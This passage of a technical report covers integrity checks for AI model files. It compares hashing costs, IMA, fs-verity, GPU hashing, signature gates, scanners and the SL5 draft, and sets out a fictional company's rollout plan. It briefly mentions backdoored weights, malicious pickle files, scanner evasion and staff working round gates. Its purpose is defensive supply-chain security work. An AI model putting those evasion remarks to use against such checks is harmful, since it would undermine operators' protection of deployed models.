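Recording a file's digest (measurement) takes about as long as checking it (appraisal), because the machine has to read and hash the whole file either way. Timing matters more, since the hashing can happen during the download, in a separate pass afterwards, or while the server loads the weights. The two kinds of gate differ mainly in the outages and labour they cause. A mistake in an enforced rule stops a server, while the same mistake in a recording system gives somebody an alert to investigate.

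### A second pass over the file

Suppose a program checks a model after the download has finished and before the server starts. It can hash one part of a file while the disk delivers the next, so the slower operation sets the pace:

added time = file size ÷ min(read rate, hash rate)

Kliukovkin measured this cost for KServe on one rented cloud machine with eight virtual processors, 32 gigabytes of memory and a disk limited to 125 MiB/s, or 131 megabytes per second. The object store was on the same machine, so internet speed played no part. The test files had the sizes of 16-bit models with one, seven and seventy billion parameters, but consisted almost entirely of random bytes. These are the median times:

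| | 2 GB | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download without a check | 1.4 s | 190.3 s | 2,220.4 s |
| Hashing during the download | 2.3 s | 190.4 s | 2,219.8 s |
| Hashing after the download | 3.3 s | 203.6 s | 3,406.8 s |

Hashing during the download added less than 0.1% at the two larger sizes. Hashing afterwards added 7.0% at 14 gigabytes and 53.4% at 140. (Kliukovkin draws no conclusions from the smallest file, because its download time varied by more than the cost of hashing it.)

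At 140 gigabytes the separate pass took 3,406.8 − 2,220.4 = 1,186 seconds, or about 20 minutes, which is reasonably close to the 1,068 seconds the formula gives for a disk of this speed. At 14 gigabytes the formula gives 107 seconds, but the pass took only 13 because the smaller file fits in the machine's memory, so the program could read it from there instead of from the disk. The program processed about 1.05 gigabytes per second, a fair estimate of how fast one processor core hashes on this machine.

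The jump from 7% to 53% therefore comes mostly from the machine's small memory. A machine with enough memory for the whole 140-gigabyte file could hash it at 1.05 gigabytes per second and finish in 133 seconds, about 6% of the download time.

### Checking again at every warm start

The KServe test server took 11.7 seconds to make its first prediction when the machine already had a local copy of the 140-gigabyte model as an image volume. A separate checking pass before each such start would raise this to 1,198 seconds, about a hundred times as long. A cluster with 20 warm starts a day would spend 6.6 hours waiting for checks, wasting 53 accelerator-hours if each server has eight accelerators.

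The factor of a hundred overstates the problem for a real language model. Kliukovkin's server loaded only a tiny test model, so the 11.7 seconds don't include copying the weights into accelerators. A real server would have to read all 140 gigabytes, which takes at least 1,068 seconds on this disk. A separate check would then roughly double the wait, which is still far too slow for a cluster that adds servers when traffic rises.

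### The same check on a faster disk

Many accelerator machines have local solid-state drives that are much faster than the test disk. The next table assumes a drive that reads 5 gigabytes per second and a core that hashes 1.05 gigabytes per second.

| Set-up | Slower operation | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| KServe test disk, one core | Reading, 0.131 GB/s | 107 s | 1,068 s |
| Fast drive, one core | Hashing, 1.05 GB/s | 13 s | 133 s |
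| Fast drive, eight cores | Reading, 5 GB/s | 3 s | 28 s |

On one core, the SHA-256 check takes nearly five times as long as reading the file. Eight cores remove this bottleneck only if the publisher splits the weights into several files or signs digests of separate sections, because SHA-256 processes data in order and cores can't share the work on a single digest.

Hash rates vary too. Dhekne (2026), in *Modelstamp*, tested a Python tool that checks a model file before Python opens it. It hashed files at 307 to 312 MiB/s. At that rate, a 140-gigabyte model would take about seven minutes, however fast the drive. The processor may explain part of the difference. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, note that modern Intel and AMD chips have special instructions for SHA-256.

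Hashing a file as it downloads can also slow the download on a faster network. Kliukovkin calls this hashing "free at any scale that matters", but his 140-gigabyte download ran at only 63 megabytes per second, about a seventeenth of the hash rate. Over a 25-gigabit connection, with a drive that can keep up, the same download would take 45 seconds, but one core would still need 133 seconds to hash it. The program would have to hash several files at once to avoid slowing the download.

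### When hashing at boot is too slow

Spina and colleagues chose authenticated decryption for the weights because they consider hashing more than 100 gigabytes at boot, as IMA would, unacceptably slow. They don't report a timing, but by the formula, a separate pass over 100 gigabytes takes about 13 minutes on the KServe test disk, 95 seconds on the fast drive with one core, and 20 seconds with eight.

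The objection is reasonable for the slow disk, particularly on a machine that starts often and keeps its model locally. IMA reuses its result until the machine reboots, so an ordinary server that restarts once a month loses 13 minutes a month. In a design that starts a new confidential virtual machine for every pod, each new pod would have the same 13-minute delay.

The objection is much weaker if the machine downloads the model at every boot. At the download speed in Kliukovkin's test, 100 gigabytes takes 26 minutes, and the machine can hash the data during that time.

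Decryption also weakens the case against hashing, because the loading program has to read every byte to decrypt it and can compute digests as it goes. This takes processor time but no second read. Spina and colleagues have therefore shown a problem with IMA's separate pass, not with computing digests of weights in general. Decryption alone doesn't replace comparing the digests with a signed manifest, but most machines that already decrypt the model can do this with acceptable overhead.

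*Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud*, a 2019 paper, reports no noticeable slowdown in compiling the Linux kernel while IMA measured every file that the root user read. This doesn't establish that IMA would have as little effect on a model server, because compiling involves many small files with a lot of computation between reads, while a model server must read a few enormous files before it can do anything useful.

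### Reusing an earlier result

A machine that has verified a model once could save the result and skip the next check. Spoczynski and Melara warn that a saved result becomes stale if someone modifies the model afterwards, and that attackers may target the saved results.

Tying the result to a digest, as Kliukovkin recommends, saves time only if the machine can detect changes to the file without hashing it again.

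The container runtime checks an image's digest during the pull, then reuses the unpacked copy and relies on its own protected storage to keep that copy unchanged. The 11.7-second warm start was too short for the machine to have reread 140 gigabytes from that disk, so the result depends on nobody having altered the copy since the pull. An intruder with administrator rights on the machine could alter it.

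Packaging a model as an image also makes the first start slower, because the runtime writes the image to disk and then unpacks it. The first start of a 140-gigabyte model took 4,586 seconds from an image volume and 2,319 seconds from object storage. Each later start on the same machine saves about 2,430 seconds compared with another download, so one later start makes up for the delay. A 14-gigabyte model needs three later starts to make up for it. The machine must also keep disk space free for a permanent copy.

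For ordinary files on a local disk, IMA caches its results, so its checks add little time to repeated starts until the machine reboots. With fs-verity's hash trees, checks add little time even after a reboot.

### Hashing the bytes the server reads

With fs-verity, the first start after a download still includes reading the whole model to build the hash tree. For 140 gigabytes on the KServe test disk, that would take 18 to 20 minutes. At later starts, hashing would easily keep up with that disk, but on the fast drive it could become the bottleneck unless several cores share the work. These are estimates from the formula, since Kliukovkin's tests didn't include fs-verity.

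A program can do something similar without the kernel's help. It reads the file into memory, hashes it there, and loads the model from those bytes instead of opening the file again. This also leaves no time for anyone to replace the file between the check and the load. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) reports that, inside a confidential virtual machine, the median loading time was 6.2 seconds with this method and 5.6 seconds with ordinary loading.

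The paper's estimate is an 8% increase in start-up time, but the 95% interval runs from a 10% decrease to a 30% increase, so the difference may be chance. Earlier checks had also read the relevant files during boot, so the experiment gives little evidence of the effect on a slow disk. For a very large model, the program would need either enough memory for the whole file or signed digests of smaller pieces.

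### Hashing on the accelerator

Gan and Ghodsi's Sentry moves the hashing to the GPU. The server copies the weights into GPU memory, where thousands of threads each hash a block of 8,192 bytes. Sentry then builds a hash tree from the digests and checks a signature that covers the root hash. The server has to copy the weights to the GPU anyway, so it doesn't need to read the file a second time.

The largest model in Sentry's tests was GPT2-XL, with 1.6 billion parameters and 8.6 gigabytes of data. Hashing it on the CPU took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function. Sentry's largest gain, up to 500 times, came from lattice hashing, a way of combining digests that Sigstore doesn't support. With a hash tree, its best result was 269 times faster, but that was for SHA-3, which lacks the CPU support that SHA-256 has. For SHA-256, which many manifests use, Sentry was between 1.1 and 30 times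 faster on the main test card, and up to 52 times faster on NVIDIA's A100.

Memory use depends on how Sentry reads the weights. The simplest version copies the model's layers, which are scattered around the graphics processor's memory, into one continuous block, and this doubles the memory the model needs. Another version hashes each layer in place. It uses only 54 extra megabytes for GPT2-XL and was usually the fastest as well.

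Several limits matter for a gate:

- Sentry checks the weights after loading. If the file is a malicious pickle, its code has already run.
- It hashes the numbers in memory, not the files on disk. The template, tokeniser and custom code need another check.
- Its tree gives a different digest from an ordinary SHA-256 hash of the file, so the publisher has to sign that digest too.
- It supports only NVIDIA's graphics processors, and the largest test model was a sixteenth the size of a 140-gigabyte one.

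Gan and Ghodsi also designed Sentry for systems that copy data from storage to the graphics processor without involving the main processor. Their tests used a compatibility mode in which data still passed through main memory, so the results don't show the full benefit of the direct route.

Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs make larger claims for a framework with a similar aim. They say it would cut the check of a 100-gigabyte model from minutes to seconds, but their paper doesn't report the timings behind this. They also promise less than a millisecond per gigabyte, but just moving one gigabyte to the graphics processor takes 31 milliseconds at the paper's figure of 32 gigabytes per second for that link.

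Spoczynski and Melara's case against hashing on ordinary processors is also inconsistent. They estimate that hashing 10,000 model variants of 50 gigabytes each would take 50 to 100 hours, which is 1.4 to 2.8 gigabytes per second. At that speed, 100 gigabytes would take 36 to 72 seconds, but elsewhere they say it takes "several minutes".

Their sample loader would lose much of the benefit in any case, because it reads the file into main memory, hashes it on the graphics processor, and then opens the file on disk again to load the model. A slow disk may have to read the whole file twice, and an attacker can replace the file between the two reads. Until someone publishes timings for models of 100 gigabytes or more, spreading the hashing over several processor cores is the safer way to save time.

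### What blocking can interrupt

An enforced signature check can fail even when the model is fine. The publisher may never have signed it, an attacker may have deleted the signature to stop new servers from starting, or the service that supplies trusted keys may be down. Even without a signature check, KServe's storage initialiser ran out of memory on a 140-gigabyte model, and the system kept killing it until Kliukovkin raised its memory limit fourfold. If the signature check runs inside the same program, staff may mistake a failure caused by the memory limit for tampering.

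Every service that a check needs adds some downtime. If a check depends on three services, each available 99.9% of the time and failing independently, it can finish 99.7% of the time. For the other 26 or so hours a year, new servers can't start, though running ones continue. These outages may come when new servers are needed, because a wider network fault can crash servers and also stop their replacements from starting.

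A busy cluster can also overload such a service by itself. Chainguard's *So you want to check image signatures in Kubernetes…?* describes this for container images. One deployment may create many pods, and each triggers a separate signature request. The registry may start refusing requests, and the backlog can slow the whole cluster's control system. If 200 new pods each need one image signature and one model signature, the checker sends 400 requests about two digests. Caching the answers would reduce this to two requests, but somebody has to write the software so that later checks wait for the first answer instead of sending their own requests.

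Kliukovkin didn't measure how long signature checks take, but he notes that the time doesn't depend on the model's size. The checks could therefore matter most for small files. One core can hash an 8.4-megabyte adapter in about eight milliseconds, and a single exchange with a distant server often takes longer.

Replacing a signing key can cause an outage weeks later. Chainguard explains that a container signed with the old key keeps running after the operator stops accepting that key, but can't restart after a crash. Suppose 200 servers each crash about once in 30 days, at random. If nobody re-signed their files, the first would fail to restart after about four hours, and about 126 would be down within a month. The operator can avoid this by testing the new rule against everything running before enforcing it.

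The tasks the same company lists are real, although it sells a product for this purpose and so has an interest in making the work look hard. Kubernetes has many kinds of object that create containers, and a checker that gives helpful errors must be able to find the containers listed in each kind. Someone must update it when the cluster adds a new kind. A checker that inspects only pods is easier to maintain, but if it rejects a pod, the user's deployment will appear to succeed even though no server is running.

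For research teams, the biggest burden may be waiting. If 30 researchers each produce two adapters a week and a reviewer spends 15 minutes on each adapter, the reviews take 15 hours a week, more than a third of a 40-hour week. If the reviewer handles requests once a day, a one-hour experiment may not start until the next day. Researchers will then look for ways round the gate, such as merging an adapter into a model and saving the result under a name that already has an exception.

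Chainguard gives no figures for how often these failures occur or how many hours they take, and Kliukovkin measured only delivery and hashing. An operator can get its own figures by running the rule in warn mode for a few weeks and counting the legitimate files it would have refused.

### What recording leaves people to do

Recording avoids most of these interruptions, but somebody still has to maintain the list of expected digests. According to an older version of Keylime's *Run-time Integrity Monitoring* documentation, a file that matches the measurement policy but isn't on the list puts the machine into a failed state. The project supplied a script to create a first list and encouraged users to design their own process for updating it.

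Keylime's *Runtime Integrity Monitoring* page recommends creating the list in a secure environment, ideally on an encrypted computer that never connects to the internet. That may be practical for an operating system that changes once a month, but a team that produces dozens of model variants a day would have to carry each new digest to and from the isolated computer. The team will probably need an automatic service to sign additions to the list, and that service will need as much protection as a signing key.

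Lists go out of date even when the models don't change. *PRA-TLS* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment with Keylime in which unexpected operating system updates caused false alarms. The experiment also found five ways an attacker could evade IMA. Generating the list automatically reduced these problems, but the verifier still had to monitor the machines continuously.

A small error rate can produce a lot of work. If a cluster loads 1,000 model files a day and 1% of them lack a reference value, staff get ten false alarms a day. Checking them at 15 minutes each takes two and a half hours. Over a year, staff would check 3,650 alarms and might find one attack or none. If the cluster enforced the rule instead of only raising alarms, the same missing values would block ten good files a day.

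Grouping alerts by digest saves time when one mistake affects many machines. If 200 servers load a new tokeniser that nobody registered, investigating separate alerts could take 50 hours, while investigating a single alert that lists them all might take 15 minutes. Staff should still check that every server on the list was meant to get the file.

The records take little space. At 300 bytes per entry, a 30-day training run that writes 15,360 checkpoint files adds less than five megabytes to the lists. Keeping all the checkpoints for later study would take 23.5 terabytes. An operator can keep digests for years, but has to choose which checkpoint files to keep.

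Recording also allows a bad file to do damage before anyone responds. In the 2019 bare-metal study, Keylime detected a deliberate violation in under a second once it examined the evidence, so faster checking would not shorten the delay much. The study's system could respond by revoking a server's network and disk encryption keys, which cut that server off from the others.

### Gates compared

How much protection an operator gets depends on where the check runs and what it covers. *BadEngram* reports a test in which a signed-manifest check accepted a full production checkpoint and rejected a version with six altered tensors. The check would not have detected a model that was already malicious when the publisher signed it, or a change made after the check ran.

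In the table, "one pass" is the time given by the formula at the start of this section. The last column applies when the rule covers the file and its reference value or key is sound.

| Gate | Added start time | If the check fails | Upkeep | What it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMA measurement with a remote verifier | One pass after a reboot or file change | File loads; staff get an alert | Reference values, false alarms | Nothing at loading; staff can limit later harm |
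| IMA appraisal with signatures | One pass after a reboot or file change | Kernel refuses the file | Signing, attaching signatures, key changes | Altered or unsigned files on the machine |
| IMA appraisal with fs-verity | One pass to build the tree; later, hashing during reads | Kernel refuses the file or stops the load partway | Separate digests and signatures | The same, plus changes on disk after the file is opened |
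| Admission check of a model image pinned by digest | No hashing at warm starts; first start about twice as long at 140 GB | Cluster rejects the pod | Packaging models, updating policies | Unapproved images |
| Check during download | Under 0.1% in the KServe test; more on fast networks | Server doesn't start | Digest pins or accepted signers | Altered downloads and, with a pin, names that now point elsewhere |
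| Check after download | One pass; 7.0% at 14 GB and 53.4% at 140 GB in the KServe test | Server doesn't start | Digest pins or accepted signers | Altered files on the volume at that moment |
| Key release | Evidence check and decryption | Server can't decrypt the model | Key service, reference values for firmware and software | Unverified machines; weights altered without the key |
| Hashing on the accelerator | Small for models up to 8.6 GB; untested at 140 GB | Server must discard the loaded weights | Separate digests and signatures | Altered weights, but not code that runs during loading |

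## Choosing a rule for each kind of file and cluster

Since recording a digest and checking it take about the same time, an operator might simply enforce a check on every load. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. A bad file can do harm as soon as a machine loads it.
2. People read a record only after the load.
3. Checking a file costs little more than recording it.

If all three are true, every machine should appraise every file.

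### The case for enforcing everywhere

The harm a file can do when loaded depends on its format and on the machine. A pickled checkpoint or a plug-in can run commands at once, unlike safetensors weights. Altered safetensors weights do little damage on an isolated machine where only one researcher sees the model's answers. The researcher may still fine-tune the altered model and send the result to production, which is a good reason to check files when they leave the research machines, but not every time they are loaded there.

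Staff read records late, but software can respond sooner. In the earlier example of a server answering 20 requests per second, frequent polling and automatic withdrawal cut the altered model's answers from 21,000 to 800 on average. That may be enough if the only harm is poor answers, but it isn't enough for a plug-in that steals credentials within seconds. Automatic withdrawal also brings back the outages that operators try to avoid by choosing recording.

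The premise about effort is the weakest. Hashing takes little compute, but somebody has to decide which digests or signers to accept. Automatic signing removes much of this work, but an automatic signature doesn't mean that anyone has approved the file.

Pearcy (2025), in *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains*, writes that backdoored libraries in the attack on the software company SolarWinds went undetected for months partly because they had a valid signature. Pearcy writes for HiddenLayer, which sells a model scanner, and uses the example to argue for scanning. The example is also a reason not to sign every file automatically so that signatures can be required everywhere, because staff may come to trust files that nobody has examined.

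The argument therefore works for files that run code and for finished models that serve customers. It is much less convincing for research files that change every hour and never leave an isolated machine.

### The case for recording everywhere

Supporters of recording files instead of refusing them can argue that refusals cause outages and will mostly block good files, because attacks are probably rare while missing signatures and expired keys are ordinary mistakes. Records also cover files that nobody has listed yet. If somebody discovers a backdoor months later, records help staff respond, and they can replace the server or go back to an earlier checkpoint.

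Blocking a file could plausibly cause an outage, but a refusal usually stops only a new server while the existing ones keep running. Blocking also doesn't sacrifice valuable old records, because a machine can record a file's digest and still refuse to load it. The claim that staff can repair the damage is the hardest to defend, because they can't recover weights that an intruder has copied or undo what a customer did because of a bad answer.

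A rough comparison helps to decide between the two. Enforcing a check is worthwhile if

*b* × *H* > *f* × *C*

where *b* is the number of bad files the check would stop in a year, *H* is the harm each would do before staff responded to an alert, *f* is the number of good files the check would refuse, and *C* is the cost of each refusal.

In the earlier cluster where 1% of 1,000 daily loads lack a reference value, an enforced check would refuse 3,650 good files a year. If each refusal takes an hour of work to resolve and the check stops one bad file a year, enforcement is worthwhile only if that file would have done harm equivalent to more than 3,650 hours of work, or about two years for one person. If a few weeks of recording before enforcement reduced the share of loads without a reference value to 0.01%, the harm needed to justify the check would fall to about 37 hours of work, and replacing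 every credential on a cluster could easily take longer than that.

Few operators can estimate *b* well, so the formula is more useful for comparing files than for calculating a budget. Under the formula, enforcement is the better choice for plug-ins, which change rarely and can do great harm, and recording is better for experimental adapters.

### Rules that need no signature

An operator can refuse many dangerous files without knowing their digests or signers. Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) guidance, which agencies from seven other countries co-signed, recommends weight formats that can't execute code, fixed graph formats, and loading options that accept only weights. According to the guidance, these rarely have significant downsides. The loading options are the least reliable of the three, as the flaw in PyTorch's own option showed. To enforce a format rule, the operator should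 inspect a file's contents as well as its name, since anyone can rename a pickle file.

Banning pickle doesn't stop malicious code that comes with the weights in other files. The same guidance warns that attackers can put such code in a script that runs after installation or in a step that prepares the model's input. An operator can forbid servers to run any code from a model's repository. If a model needs its own code, engineers can copy that code into the company's repository, review it and build it into the server's container image. Later changes by the publisher have no effect until somebody reviews them.

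Restricting sources is equally simple. Production machines can download only from the company's own store, and a separate intake job brings in models from outside. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends reputable providers but tells organisations to treat everything from the web as untrusted. A permitted source can still publish a bad file, and an account or model name can pass to a new owner.

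| Rule | What it stops | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted formats | Code that runs when weights load | Backdoored weights, altered templates |
| No code from model repositories | Programs supplied with a model | Flaws in the server's own software |
| Permitted sources | Lookalike names, direct downloads from strangers | Bad files from a permitted source |
| Scanning | Known malicious patterns | New hiding methods, hidden behaviour |

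### What scanners find and miss

A pickle scanner reads a file's instructions without running them and checks for calls to dangerous functions, such as one that starts another program. Some scanners also check for malware hidden in a model's weights or metadata. Safetensors files can also contain such malware, but another program has to extract and run it.

A scanner that relies on a list of dangerous functions will miss any that aren't on the list. It may also parse an unusual file differently from Python and never reach the malicious part. Attackers can test their files against public scanners before uploading them, so a scanner's success with old samples may be a poor guide to whether it will catch the next attack.

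The Australian Cyber Security Centre, citing 2025 research, reports that people continue to upload malicious model files to popular sharing sites without security checks flagging them. It gives no miss rate, and it warns that it can be hard to verify how well these tools work. The altered files in Arif and colleagues' 2026 attack also pass a scanner that examines each file alone. A clean scan is therefore only weak evidence that a file is safe, though a positive result is still a good reason to stop and investigate.

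Scanning and signing work best together. As Pearcy explains, a scan shows what a file contained when it was scanned, and a signature can show that the deployed file is the one the scanner examined. An intake job can scan a model once, then sign its digest together with the scanner's version. Production machines then check the signature instead of scanning the model again. When the scanner improves, staff can look up which approved models passed only the old version.

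### Plug-ins are programs

A plug-in runs with its host program's permissions, so it needs the rules for software, regardless of the rules for models. The Australian Cyber Security Centre mentions a published AI library that was compromised in 2024, causing users to unknowingly install cryptocurrency-mining malware. Pinning the library to an earlier, reviewed version would have kept the malware out, but a list of permitted names would not have, because users meant to install that library.

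The safest arrangement is to build plug-ins into the server's container image and prevent servers from installing packages at startup. The image then has one digest that admission control can check. The guidance also recommends testing software for malware and known flaws, listing its components, and giving it only the permissions it needs.

A signature on the image can include details of how the company built it. *Kube-Policies BinauthZ* describes how Block, a financial technology company, checks these details, which include the source repository, commit, branch and build system. In one of Block's tests, the cluster rejects an image that has a signature from a trusted key but lists the wrong build system.

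An operator could use the same method to require that plug-ins come from a branch where two people approve every change. The key that signs plug-ins should also differ from the one that signs weights, because otherwise anyone who can release a model can also release a program.

### The SL5 draft standard

The strictest published proposal is the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026). They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants AI laboratories to be able to reach Security Level 5 (SL5) by 2028 or 2029. SL5 is RAND's term for protection that could plausibly stop the most capable state attackers. The draft assumes these attackers can mount an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

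The draft puts the most sensitive weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated networks for systems that need direct access to those weights. Programs there are blocked by default and may run only after they have been tested and signed. Interactive coding is forbidden, so a researcher can't run Python in a notebook there. Outside the enclaves, researchers and AI models may run code that hasn't had a full human review, but only on confined machines with limited privileges.

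Accelerators in an enclave must also check a signature on all the code they execute, including the small programs for individual mathematical operations. A compromised host could still leak data by running signed operations in a particular order. The draft suggests having firmware check the order, or merging operations into larger programs verified in advance. Current accelerators don't meet all of the draft's requirements. For example, code verification on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on the main processor.

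These rules mostly concern code. The draft is an overlay, a set of additions to the American standards body NIST's catalogue of security controls, and it adds to control SI-7 in three places:

| Part of SI-7 | What the draft says to verify |
|---|---|
| SI-7(9) | The accelerator's start-up process |
| SI-7(10) | The accelerator's firmware |
| SI-7(15) | All code that runs on accelerators in the enclave |

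None of the draft's three additions to SI-7 mentions weights. NIST's base control also covers the integrity of "information", and an organisation could choose to include weights there, but the draft contains no instruction to do so. Replacing a safetensors file without changing any program would therefore not violate the additions.

Other parts of the draft make such a replacement harder. Operations on the weights need approval from two people, including at least one custodian with the highest clearance. External data must stay in a separate staging area until it passes screening, though Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available screening is insufficient against sophisticated attackers. Neither measure compares the weights with a reference value, so an organisation that follows the draft should add a signed manifest for weights, templates and configuration.

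Version 0.1 is a preliminary draft from March 2026. An apparent working copy of the SL5 Task Force (2026) website still lists version 0.1 but shows an update on 4 June, so the details may have changed.

### Official guidance and developers' practice

In April 2024, the US National Security Agency published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, according to CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024). The guidance is mainly for organisations that run externally developed AI systems on their own premises or in private clouds, especially where the threat is high. It doesn't apply to organisations that only use AI systems deployed by others.

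Duo's *NSA Advisory Sheds Light on Securely Deploying AI Systems* quotes the NSA's advice that operators should inspect imported models in a secure development zone before tuning, training or deployment, and use approved AI-specific scanners where these exist. Operators should also use signatures and checksums to confirm the origin and integrity of files.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre guidance, updated in March 2026, goes further on approval by recommending a registry of specific model versions that the organisation has verified, tested and approved, with new tests for each version. But it lets each organisation decide which measures to prioritise. CoSAI adds that users must check the signer against their own policy before they check the files. An operator can follow much of this advice by keeping an approved list and running a check at download, but still has to decide what happens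 when the check fails.

Public information about frontier developers is less useful here. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, and Anthropic co-wrote the paper on confidential inference. The SL5 draft thanks security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI for contributing, but says this doesn't imply endorsement. None of this shows which files these companies' own clusters refuse to load.

### One company with four zones

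Suppose a fictional company called Marlow has a research sandbox, a shared training cluster, production servers for customers, and a high-security enclave for its most capable model. It records the digest of every model file in all four zones. Its rules for blocking differ:

| Zone | Checkpoints | Adapters | Plug-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research sandbox | Load if the format is permitted | Load if the format is permitted | Load from the company's package store |
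| Shared training | Refuse at resume if they don't match the manifest recorded at saving | The same; imported adapters must pass intake | Refuse unless reviewed and built into a signed image |
| Production inference | Refuse unless pinned and approved | Refuse unless approved with this base model and precision | Refuse unless reviewed and built into a signed, pinned image |
| High-security enclave | Refuse imports unless two people approve; check the manifest at resume | Refuse unless two people approve the combination | Refuse unless tested, signed and on the permitted list |

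Templates, tokenisers and configuration follow the rule for checkpoints, because Marlow lists them in the same manifest. Quantised copies count as new models and need their own approval.

**The research sandbox.** Marlow's researchers produce 60 adapters a week, and reviewing them all would take the 15 hours calculated earlier. Marlow therefore lets researchers load adapters in the sandbox without review, and reviews only those good enough for production, perhaps three a week, which takes 45 minutes. It can allow this because the sandbox machines hold no production credentials and can't write to shared storage. Researchers also need to try unfamiliar plug-ins, which they do in virtual machines that Marlow deletes each night. If they need an old pickled checkpoint, one of these machines converts it to safetensors. The main remaining risk is that a malicious plug-in alters an adapter before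 it leaves the sandbox, so Marlow tests adapters again outside it.

On the shared training cluster, several teams use the same storage, and one team's altered checkpoint could spoil weeks of another's work. Nobody can approve a checkpoint by hand every three hours, so Marlow uses the separate recording service described earlier, for adapters as well as checkpoints. Plug-ins get a stricter rule because they run with a job's permissions, which may include access to several teams' data.

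**Production inference.** Customers depend on these servers, and the set of permitted files changes only a few times a week, so Marlow can require approval for every change. Each deployment pins the manifest of its base model, and the storage initialiser checks the files during the download. A loading service admits only approved combinations of adapter, base model and precision. Plug-ins come with the server's image, so adding one to production requires a new image. Marlow also keeps the previous release approved so staff can return to it without requesting an exception.

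**The high-security enclave.** Theft or sabotage in the enclave could cause damage that Marlow can't repair, so delays are easier to justify. Plug-ins follow the SL5 draft's rule for code. For weights, Marlow adds the manifest check that the draft leaves out, and puts it in the measured loading program so that a server that skips the check doesn't get the decryption key. Two people approve every imported checkpoint or adapter. They don't approve checkpoints that a training job writes inside the enclave, because a job that crashed overnight would have to wait for them before it could restart. The recording service handles those checkpoints, as it does on the shared cluster.

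For example, a researcher downloads an adapter from a public hub through the intake job, which rejects pickle files and scans the rest. The researcher can use the adapter in the sandbox the same day. If the results are good, testers try it with the production base model at the production precision. Production servers will load it only after an approver signs the combination.

### From inventory to enforcement

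Marlow shouldn't enforce all these rules on the first day. It can introduce them in four stages.

Marlow starts with an inventory of which files each cluster loads, where they come from and who is responsible for them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends asking suppliers for lists of the components in their software and models. These lists will miss files that employees have downloaded themselves, so Marlow spends about a month recording the digests of everything its machines load. A month is long enough to catch most scheduled jobs, though not a model that someone retrains once a quarter.

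Marlow next turns on warn mode, counts the good files that enforcement would have refused, and fixes the causes, such as missing signatures or an unlisted supplier. Warn mode needs an end date because bad files still load while it is on. Marlow moves a rule to enforce mode after two weeks without an unexplained failure. It starts with production plug-ins, since they are few and dangerous, followed by production models and, later, the shared training cluster.

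Before each switch, staff should try to load files that the rule ought to refuse. Block runs such tests for container images each time somebody proposes a change to the checking software. Its tests sign images with real tools and try to deploy them, since a test with a simulated verifier would miss faults in the verifier itself. Marlow can adapt them for models:

| Test file | Expected result |
|---|---|
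| Correct signer and approved version | Loads |
| Valid signature from another team's key | Refused |
| Correct key, wrong build system | Refused |
| No signature | Refused |
| Old version with a valid signature | Refused |
| Approved adapter with an untested base model | Refused |

The gate also has to handle failures unrelated to the file. Block separates permanent errors, such as an invalid signature, from temporary ones, such as an unavailable key service. Neither counts as a successful check, but the software stores only permanent results, so a request that failed during a brief outage can succeed a minute later. An engineer who signs an image after it is refused may still have to wait, because the stored refusal can last an hour.

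Block's alerts cover unusual numbers of rejections, slow responses, and failures that let workloads through in system namespaces. Marlow needs the last kind most, because without it a gate that has stopped checking looks the same as one that has had nothing to reject.

### Who may sign and who may grant an exception

Marlow gives each kind of signer a limited role. Training jobs sign for the origin of the files they write. The testing team signs approvals for production, and the platform team signs plug-ins and server images. Nobody approves a file they made themselves. If a training job's key leaks, an attacker can forge a checkpoint's origin but not its approval.

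Sometimes a file has to load before the usual process is complete, for example when a faulty model is giving customers wrong answers and the only fix is still waiting for tests. The team that wants an exception shouldn't be the one to grant it. At Marlow, the security engineer on duty can approve an exception for up to 24 hours, and one of up to seven days needs a second person's approval. Each exception is a signed statement that lists the file's digest, the zone, the reason and an end date. It identifies the file by digest because an exception for a folder or a team would also cover files added later.

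The gate checks the end date and rejects the file afterwards unless somebody has renewed the exception. A server still using the file may then fail to restart after a crash, as with a replaced signing key. Marlow therefore warns the responsible team a day before a seven-day exception ends and replaces the server by the deadline. Switching a whole rule from enforce mode to warn mode also counts as an exception and needs the same approval and end date.

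The gate should verify every file, including exempt ones, record the result, and ignore only the failure that the exception covers. In Block's sample policy, the software removes exempt images from the list before it verifies signatures, so it never checks whether their signatures are valid. If an engineer requests an exception for a missing test result and the file also has an invalid signature, the gate should still refuse the file.

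### Withdrawing a file that servers are using

Suppose 200 production servers are running a model when testers discover a backdoor in it. Revoking the model's approval stops new servers from loading it, but those 200 keep the weights in memory, and a crashed container may reload its local copy.

Marlow first changes the deployment's digest pin to the previous approved release, so that new servers have something safe to load. It then adds the withdrawn digest to the block list and clears any stored results, because with a cache like Block's the gate might otherwise accept the withdrawn file for up to an hour. Next, Marlow searches its records for every machine that has opened the file, including sandbox machines, and searches its lineage statements for adapters, merged models and quantised copies made with it.

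How quickly Marlow can replace a model depends on how much capacity it can spare. If replacing a batch takes 12 minutes, batches of 20 servers take two hours in total and leave 90% of the servers running. Batches of 100 take 24 minutes but leave only half running. The slower method is adequate when the model is only slightly worse than its predecessor, but a backdoor that attackers are already using may justify turning off the affected service at once.

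A plug-in or pickle file that ran malicious code needs a different response, because deleting the file doesn't end the attacker's access. Marlow has to isolate the machines that ran it immediately, replace every credential they could reach, and rebuild the machines from clean images. It should also check the files those machines wrote, including any they signed.

Staff then need to confirm that the withdrawn model is gone. They can't tell from IMA's current list, because the old model's entry stays until the machine restarts. Marlow deletes the local copies and restarts each machine once its servers have moved elsewhere. If the model's digest appears in the new list, something on that machine has opened the model again.
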